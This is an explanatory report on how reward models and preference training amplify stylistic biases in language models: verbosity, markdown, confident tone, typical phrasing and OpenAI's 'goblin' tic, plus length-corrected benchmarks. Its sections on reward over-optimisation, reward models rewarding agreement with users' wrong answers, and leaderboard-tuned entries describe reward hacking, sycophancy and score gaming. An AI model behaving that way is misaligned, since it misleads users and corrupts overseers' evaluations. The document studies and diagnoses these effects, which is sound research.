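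A reward model's results on RM-Bench may also predict how the language model it trains will write. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models from one series with the language models trained against them. The more accurate a reward model was on the Hard chat comparisons, the less the test results of the language model trained against it depended on length and markdown. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule.

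### Confident answers and familiar styles

Reward models can also penalise answers that sound unsure. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to factual and reasoning questions. All five of their reward models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer had the hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. Training against them would encourage a language model to sound certain whether or not it was right.

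They also tested agreement with the user, using only questions that a reward model otherwise got right. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the reward models scored that answer higher in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues had found that reward models favoured flattery no more than people did, but they tested a flattering tone, and a reward model can treat that neutrally while still scoring agreement too highly.

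Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models respond to the style of particular language models. There is no list of words that defines the style of Llama or Qwen, so they used probabilities. They took 4,800 answers to realistic prompts and measured how predictable each one was to ten instruct models from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. For language model $m$ they then calculated

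$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

where $s_m(y \mid x)$ is the logarithm of the probability that $m$ gives to answer $y$, divided by the answer's size in bytes. Subtracting the median for the other nine models removes what they have in common, since a plain, ordinary sentence is predictable to all of them. A high value means that the answer is unusually typical of $m$.

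Every reward model's scores had a weak but consistent relation to this number, whereas an unbiased reward model's should have none. The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12. For some individual language models it was between 0.2 and 0.4, which would account for 4 to 16 per cent of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers. Some correlations were positive and others negative, so a reward model may favour one model's style and penalise another's.

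These correlations may partly reflect quality. If good answers are more predictable to one language model than to the others, a reward model that recognises good answers will appear to favour that model's style. Fein and colleagues accept that style and content are hard to separate here, and found no simple correction. They could not test the styles of GPT or Claude, because the calculation needs probabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic do not provide.

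If the effect is real, it could help a verbal tic spread between companies. Preference data contain many answers from a few popular models. A reward model that learned to score their phrasing highly would reward the same phrasing in any other model it was used to train.

### Literary nonsense

None of these experiments tests ornate prose separately, meaning figures of speech, rare words or a solemn tone that make text harder to read without adding content. The best-known evidence comes from Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, who tested OpenAI's models as judges of literary quality. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 AFP report carried by The Star, describes his method.

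Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched variations, adding words from categories such as body parts, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon. One of the most extreme began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void". The models rated each text out of ten for literary quality, and he repeated the tests many times.

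The models consistently rated such nonsense above the plain sentences. Heilig tested OpenAI's releases from GPT-5 (August 2025) to GPT-5.4. The effect persisted when he turned on reasoning mode, in which the models work through a problem before answering. Adding nonsense to an argument also changed how the models evaluated it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

The plain sentences are a weak comparison because they have no literary ambition. A person asked about literary quality might also rate them low and prefer something strange. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who took no part in the research, told AFP it was not clear to him that people are so very different. AFP's report mentions no human ratings of the same texts. A stronger test would include a good passage about the man and the camera, to see whether the models could distinguish it from the nonsense.

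AFP's report contains no statement from OpenAI. Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025, and he noticed afterwards that GPT's responses described some of his phrases as a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had seen his work and adjusted the model. Online discussions of the experiment may instead have entered a later model's training data. Either way, GPT-5.4 still showed the effect with other texts.

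### How the case compares with the case for length

Researchers have traced the preference for longer answers through every step, from the raters' choices to the finished answers. The evidence on bold type and lists is nearly as complete, because Zhang and colleagues added a preference for them to the data and traced it into both the reward model and the language model.

The evidence on jargon is weaker. Jargon is slightly more common in chosen answers, and reward models penalise it much less than people do. But Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a language model to see whether it would use more jargon.

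The direct evidence on ornate prose is limited to one company's models, acting as LLM judges, giving high marks to one researcher's nonsense texts. A trained reward model might score the same texts differently. None of these studies counted needless metaphors in preference data or trained a language model on pairs that differed only in ornament. The closest results concern narrower habits. Peng and colleagues found that chosen answers contained the Mandarin "not X, but Y" construction more often than rejected ones, while Juzek and Ward's test of words such as "nuanced" was compatible with no preference.

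Heilig suggests that a preference for pseudo-literary text could pass from one version to the next because developers increasingly use models to judge other models. This is plausible, because LLM judges do supply preference data, and a judge that scored obscure imagery highly would encourage more of it. But OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-5 to write fiction, so it is an inference that such judges shaped its prose. Successive versions could also share the preference because they shared training data or human raters. A model that learned from its training text to associate obscure imagery with literature might both write it and rate it highly, even if no LLM judge had ever scored its prose.

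## How does a slight preference become a habit in every answer?

Raters' measured preferences are often slight. In WebGPT the longer answer won 55.7 per cent of the time. Juzek and Ward's participants chose the abstract with more of the marked words 52.4 per cent of the time, which is compatible with no preference. A slight preference can still become a habit in most of a model's answers, because preference training keeps moving probability towards whatever scores higher instead of reproducing the raters' choices in proportion. The KL penalty limits how far the probability moves.

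### How the exact solution multiplies a preference

Suppose that raters really do choose the answer with a certain phrase 52.4 per cent of the time when two answers are otherwise the same. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a difference in score of

$$r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}} = \ln\frac{0.524}{0.476} \approx 0.096$$

Suppose also that the starting model uses the phrase in a share $p$ of its answers. The exact solution to the RLHF objective then gives the share after training, $p'$:

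$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{0.096/\beta}$$

If the phrase starts in 2 per cent of answers, the result depends heavily on $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty.

| β | Odds of the phrase multiplied by | Share of answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 12% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 71% |

The raters' odds in favour of the phrase are only 1.1 to 1. With β = 1, training multiplies the model's odds of using the phrase by 1.1 once. With β = 0.1 it does this ten times, and with β = 0.02 fifty times.

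The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the preference exactly, that training has converged on the solution, and that answers with and without the phrase don't differ in anything else that affects the score. Real training runs don't fully meet any of these conditions. A reward model can exaggerate a preference, as many do with length, or fail to learn it. The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the scores.

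Other differences between answers matter most when β is small. With β = 0.02, a lead of one whole point multiplies an answer's odds by about 5 × 10²¹, so a handful of top-scoring answers would receive nearly all the probability. The phrase would then become common or disappear depending on whether those few answers contained it. Gentler selection, such as picking the best of 30 answers, amplifies the preference much less. If scores also vary for unrelated reasons, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, this method raises the phrase's share only from 2 to about 2.4 per cent.

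Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a rule that drops the assumption about other differences. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the rule applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks:

$$p' - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's answers with the feature, $m_0$ is the same average over its answers without it, and $Z$ is the average over all its answers. The feature spreads whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The phrase can spread even if raters don't like it, as long as it appears in answers that score well for other reasons.

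Training can make a phrase more common even if answers containing it score lower on average, as long as a few of them score high enough. Suppose every answer without the phrase scores 0, while nine in ten answers with it score −0.1 and the tenth scores 0.3, for an average of −0.06. With β = 1, the share of answers containing the phrase falls slightly, from 2 to 1.9 per cent. With β = 0.1, it rises from 2 to 4.6 per cent, because the exponential then gives much more weight to the rare high scores.

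Shapira and colleagues found that whether agreeing or correcting answers scored higher on average predicted whether selection would increase or decrease sycophancy. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the answers with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. On those questions, best-of-n selection increased sycophancy as n grew, and on the rest it reduced it. They did not test phrases or other points of style.

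A habit isn't necessarily weaker when training fails to converge. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the exact solution tends to concentrate on few answers when the penalty is weak. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a model may be unable to represent the exact solution, in which case training with a small β tends towards an even narrower set of acceptable answers. This prediction is qualitative and concerns rewards that mark an answer as right or wrong, but it is a reason not to treat the table as an upper limit.

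### When the score rises and the answers get worse

In the example, the reward model matches the raters' preference exactly. In practice it makes mistakes, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates. In 2022, OpenAI blamed this over-optimisation for part of ChatGPT's verbosity. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how it develops.

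The researchers needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the human raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised language models against the smaller reward models, using either PPO or best-of-n selection, and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the gold model.

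Both scores rose at first. Later the smaller reward model's score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and fell. The researchers measured distance from the starting model as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and found that these curves fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at a distance of $a/2b$, and the gain disappears at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

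Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, the longer answer may be better in every training pair, but that pattern may not hold for the much longer answers that optimisation produces. In other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, they had seen optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. Random errors in the reward model would not explain the decline, because if each score were the true score plus independent, bell-shaped noise, choosing higher scores would still improve the answers, though by less than it seemed.

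Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty kept the model closer to its starting point but gave no better gold score at any given distance, so it worked much like stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The gold score stands for the raters' verdict, so the experiment measures only how far a reward model departs from its raters. If the raters themselves liked padding, the gold score would rise with the padding. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what people want.

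Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in DPO and related methods, measured by win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and adding a length correction to the training objective did not remove the over-optimisation.

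Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters learning from it. They asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. Their answer is roughly

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

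where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that training may use up. Once $K$ passes about $\ln M$, the data support no further gain, and more optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Extra data help slowly. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 11 per cent.

The exact form of the law is less certain than the slow growth, since a curve in $\ln M$ without the square root fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so they did not test a full training run. More comparisons can bring a reward model closer to its raters, but they don't remove a bias that the raters share.

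### A preference for familiar text

One such bias may favour whatever wording is most common. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper named after a prompting method it proposes, argue that raters prefer typical text. They base this on psychological research, which has found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to take text that is easy to process for more truthful and better. A base model provides a measure of typicality, because it gives familiar wording a higher probability. The researchers therefore write the reward as

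$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $u$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The full version also has a noise term, which is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels in any comparison. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, putting this reward into the exact solution gives

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(A \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(B \mid x)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)^{\gamma} e^{(u(x,A)-u(x,B))/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

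An exponent above 1 shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. Suppose the starting model has three equally good ways to open the notice about the library, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. An exponent of 2 raises the most common opening to 66 per cent, and an exponent of 5 raises it to 92 per cent, even if nobody thinks it is better than the others. When answers are equally good, as they often are in creative writing, the preference for familiar text favours the same one every time.

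To look for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people marked each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal marks for correctness, the more typical answer tended to have the higher mark for helpfulness. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B's base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5's, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was rated more helpful about 59 per cent of the time.

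They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. Base models gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 54 to 62 per cent of pairs. These pairs are weaker evidence about what people prefer, because they were not matched for correctness and GPT-4 supplied the labels in one of the datasets.

Two answers marked equally correct can still differ in quality. The clearer and better organised one may also be more predictable to a base model, so some of the estimated α could reflect a sensible preference for clarity. An experiment with rewrites that change only how familiar the wording is would separate that preference from a preference for familiar wording.

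The estimate also has to be rescaled before it goes into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. Inserting 0.57 directly, with β = 0.1, would give an exponent of 6.7. For answers of 100 tokens, the matching α is 0.0057 and the exponent is only about 1.06. If one answer's tokens are on average 20 per cent more probable than another's, training at β = 0.1 would still multiply the odds of the more typical answer over the other by about 2.8.

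Models do narrow their answers. Asked five times for a joke about cars, one model in the study gave the same joke about a flat tyre each time. Three stories that had to begin "Without a goodbye" all continued with a woman named Elara who had vanished and left her side of the bed cold. The researchers also had versions of Tülu 3 70B saved at different stages of training write poems, and scored how much the poems differed in meaning, from 0 to 100 per cent. The base model's poems scored 45.4 per cent, the SFT model's 20.8 and the DPO model's 10.8.

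DPO halved the variety that was left, as the theory predicts. But the larger drop in percentage points came during SFT, before any preference data was used, so rater bias can't explain it directly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to instruction training more broadly. When prompts called for an even random choice among options, instruct models gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls.

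A simpler source of some clichés is the post-training data itself. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock pattern in one open model's fiction, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in that data.

Typicality bias explains repeated openings and plots better than it explains unusual words. The Llama base model hardly ever used "nuanced", for example, and a general preference for familiar text would seldom favour such a rare word, except in contexts where the base model was already likely to use it. Overuse of a rare word more plausibly comes from the SFT examples or from a reward that happens to favour it.

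### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI found a reward of that kind in its own training. The company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, though it says the habit may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI was checking for verbal tics when a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked it to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

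The numbers did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when OpenAI and its users noticed a larger increase. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities at the time, and the creatures appeared mostly in one called "Nerdy". It produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions explain part of this, since they asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

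OpenAI then looked for a cause in training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word. That figure doesn't show how large the differences in score were, but repeated training can amplify even a small difference.

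The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. In the exact solution, which treats every prompt separately, a reward given under one set of instructions has no effect on answers under another. A real model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so what it learns in one setting can carry over to others. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy instructions and found that the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion.

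The habit could also return through the training data. Developers reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If the rewarded answers mention goblins, the next round of SFT teaches the model to imitate those answers, and it then mentions goblins more often. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but most uses of "frog" were relevant to the question.

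OpenAI has direct evidence that the reward favoured these words, but it is less clear how much of the later spread came from shared parameters and how much from reused answers. GPT-5.5 was released without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. That fits the reuse explanation, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it too. OpenAI also doesn't explain why a reward for nerdiness favoured goblins.

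OpenAI built this reward to produce a particular personality, so the case is evidence of how a reward can spread a tic, but we can learn little from it about raters' tastes. The account describes no comparison in which people preferred answers with goblins.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and similar creatures dropped in GPT-5.4's reasoning version. It also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered out training data that contained them. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's employees noticed that it favoured goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, so the company added an instruction to Codex, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces. It tells the model not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the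 user's request. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users switch the instruction off.

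## How much of a model's measured helpfulness is style?

Developers often judge a round of training by comparing the new model with others on public tests. The best-known tests of helpfulness, like preference data, rely on comparisons between two answers. A habit that raises a model's reward can therefore also raise its test score, and developers then can't tell from the score that anything is wrong.

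### From votes to a ranking

Arena was formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. According to its *FAQ*, the site converts visitors' votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Developers also use Bradley–Terry to train reward models, but Arena scores each language model as a whole rather than individual answers.

A regression finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena then rescales these scores to look like chess ratings, a step that LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls purely cosmetic. Models can share a rank when the votes don't clearly separate them.

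Nothing in this method distinguishes a model that wins because it is right from one that wins because its answers look thorough.

### Adding style to the regression

In August 2024, LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, asked why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low when users' experience suggested otherwise. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which adds four terms to the regression:

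$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores, and $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of style feature $k$ in A's answer. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so 20 extra tokens count for more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. Normalising puts the four features on a common scale. Each coefficient $\gamma_k$ measures how much its feature helps an answer win, whichever model wrote it.

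Suppose that a terse model T and a wordy model W meet 200 times. In 100 of these battles, their answers are about equally long, and W wins 45. In the other 100, W's answer is much longer, by two units on the normalised scale, and W wins 57. Ordinary Bradley–Terry uses only the total. W has won 102 of 200 battles, so it ranks just above T, with a lead of $\ln(102/98) \approx 0.04$. A regression that includes length has to fit both groups:

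$$s_W - s_T = \ln\frac{45}{55} \approx -0.20, \qquad s_W - s_T + 2\gamma = \ln\frac{57}{43} \approx 0.28$$

This gives $\gamma \approx 0.24$ and puts T ahead by 0.20. If the two models always wrote answers of equal length, T would win 55 per cent of the time.

LMSYS estimated a similar coefficient for length, 0.249, from real votes. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold type were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. Between two equally strong models, one extra unit of length raises the chance of winning from 50 to 56 per cent, while one extra unit of lists raises it to less than 51. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so much of their apparent advantage on Arena may come from length.

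The correction changed the ranks of some models a great deal.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of these models had tied for sixth place, but with style control they ranked from fourth to eighteenth. The leader stayed first. On a subset of hard prompts, style control moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first and GPT-4o mini from fourth to eleventh.

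Arena now publishes its rankings for text, vision, search and documents both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, so in August 2025 the site made the ranking without style control the default for search. In May 2026 it used the style-control technique to correct for two biases in a new kind of battle that interrupts an existing conversation. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

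The preference for length also appears among people who are using a chatbot rather than visiting a website to vote. For Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), registered users of a chat application compared pairs of answers during their own conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20 per cent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent. Controlling for length moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth in the ranking and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

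Two of Scale AI's other results show that votes can depend on more than an answer's wording. OpenAI's o3 often answered in plain text, without markdown, and controlling for formatting raised it from ninth to fifth. Users also tended to favour the answer that took longer to load, even after the regression accounted for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that they took the wait as a sign of deeper thought, but concedes that a factor missing from the regression could explain the pattern.

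### Telling a model to write more

AlpacaEval replaces the voters with an LLM judge. For each of 805 instructions, a version of GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the average probability the judge assigns to the tested model's answer being better.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024) tested how easily a developer could inflate this score. They told models either to answer "with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as they could without leaving out necessary information, and compared the scores with those the models got without either instruction.

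| Model | Brief | Brief, corrected | No instruction | No instruction, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

One sentence in the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected score from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent. Claude 2.1 scored below Mixtral when neither was told how much detail to give, but it would have scored above Mixtral if Claude alone had been told to give more.

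The correction estimates what the score would be if the two answers had the same length. Dubois and colleagues fitted the judge's verdicts to a regression:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\text{sd}(\ell_m - \ell_b)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x\right)$$

The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the tested model's advantage over the baseline. The next term is the effect of the length difference, $\ell_m - \ell_b$, and the tanh function makes this effect level off when the difference is large. The last term allows for the difficulty $d_x$ of each instruction, since a model may be better at some tasks than others. To get the corrected score, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. Unlike Arena's correction, this one estimates a separate effect of length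 for each model.

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only between 41.9 and 51.6. Claude 2.1 still gained five points when instructed to give detail, perhaps because some bias remained or because the detailed answers were better. The brief answers may likewise have lost points because they left out something useful.

Across 38 models, the correction also raised the score's rank correlation with Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena had no style control at the time, so its ranking included the voters' preference for length. Correcting for length probably helped because the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had favoured length more than the voters did.

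The largest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with open models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. Proprietary models, which often gave shorter answers, generally rose, with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 climbing 20 places.

Correcting for length can create a new way to inflate the score. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut them to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The corrected score was 25.9 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent before correction. Limiting the size of the length effect reduced it to 12.2 per cent. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found a less contrived weakness. Changing the target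 length for a version of Llama 3 8B moved its corrected score between 23 and 29 per cent.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and a version of it took second place on LMArena. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that testers soon noticed large differences between this version and the one available elsewhere. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head battles. The LMArena version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

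LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entrant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025). Meta had disclosed part of this at launch, when it attributed the LMArena score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" (announcement also quoted by Willison).

| Version of Llama 4 Maverick | Rank on LMArena |
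|---|---|
| Experimental | 2 |
| Experimental, with style control | 5 |
| Released | 32 |

Style control therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap. One reason may be that it counted length and markdown but not tone. Arena later added emojis and tone to the regression, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label how positive each answer sounded. The experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 fell in this ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time.

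The two versions may also have differed in substance, which others could not test because Meta did not publish the experimental one. The ranks make the gap look larger than it is. The Decoder notes that neighbouring models' scores often differ only marginally, so a model can fall many places by losing a modest number of points.

Arena changed its policies after the episode. Its current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allow only models that are generally available to the public on the leaderboard. This stops developers from advertising the score of a model nobody else can use, but they can still tune the released model for votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that heavy reliance on one leaderboard encourages this kind of overfitting.

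Votes can also influence which model a company releases. Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names and says the feedback can influence "which models move forward". If a company enters several versions and releases the one with the most votes, it is doing best-of-n selection on whole models, with voters in place of a reward model. Versions written in a style voters favour will tend to win, even if the company never trains on the votes.

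### Longer answers with mistakes in them

Preferring an answer for its style does the most harm when the answer is wrong. To test for this, Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 general questions. Some were correct, some contained factual errors, and some were correct but had the spelling or grammar of a language learner. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited those that didn't fit the design.

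Wu and Aji recruited 377 crowd workers in the United States, who had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting each choice. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged a sample of 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji call this group experts, though their expertise was in English, not in the subjects of the questions. GPT-4 and Claude-1 also served as judges.

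The results are Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Each competitor starts at 1000, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
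| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The crowd workers rated long answers with several major errors above short correct ones. Some errors were obvious. One sample answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The long answers' 55-point lead in the crowd's ratings corresponds to winning about 58 per cent of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. The experts' ratings imply instead that the short correct answers would win about 69 per cent.

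Among crowd raters, halving a correct answer's length lowered its score by 121 points, while filling it with major errors lowered it by only 66. Among experts, the errors lowered the score about twice as much as the lost length did. GPT-4 penalised major errors heavily but still rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones. Unlike the experts, it also rated correct but ungrammatical answers below fluent answers with major errors.

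The crowd's ratings are all close to 1000, and their choices matched the experts' only slightly more often than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement). Many of the votes were probably careless. Public votes may have the same weakness, although Arena visitors at least choose their own questions. The experiment is weaker evidence about padding, because a correct 100-word answer can contain more useful advice than a correct 50-word one.

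Wu and Aji then asked the judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This made GPT-4 noticeably better at penalising factual errors but didn't significantly improve the crowd's judgements, perhaps because the crowd hadn't noticed the errors.

Later studies raise similar doubts about LLM judges. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tests judges of research ideas by pairing a strong idea in plain words with a weak one presented persuasively, much as RM-Bench pairs plain correct answers with elaborate faulty ones. It also checks whether the judge recognises the better idea when style does not interfere, because a judge that gave every idea the same score would be unaffected by style but useless.

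### Should a ranking remove style?

Anyone who wants to know what a model can do has good reason to remove the effect of length from its score. A user can change an answer's length with one sentence in the prompt, as the AlpacaEval experiment did, so a lead that depends on length is little help in choosing a model. If developers train models to raise the uncorrected score, they also have a reason to make every answer longer, including answers to people who wanted a short one.

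But people read the answers as written. A clear list can save a reader time, and an explanation lets the reader check a conclusion. LMSYS notes that on a reasoning question, working through the steps can make an answer both longer and better. The regression would attribute some of that improvement to length and remove it. Dubois and colleagues likewise describe comparison at equal length as a simplifying assumption. Their corrected score doesn't measure how useful the two answers were at their original lengths.

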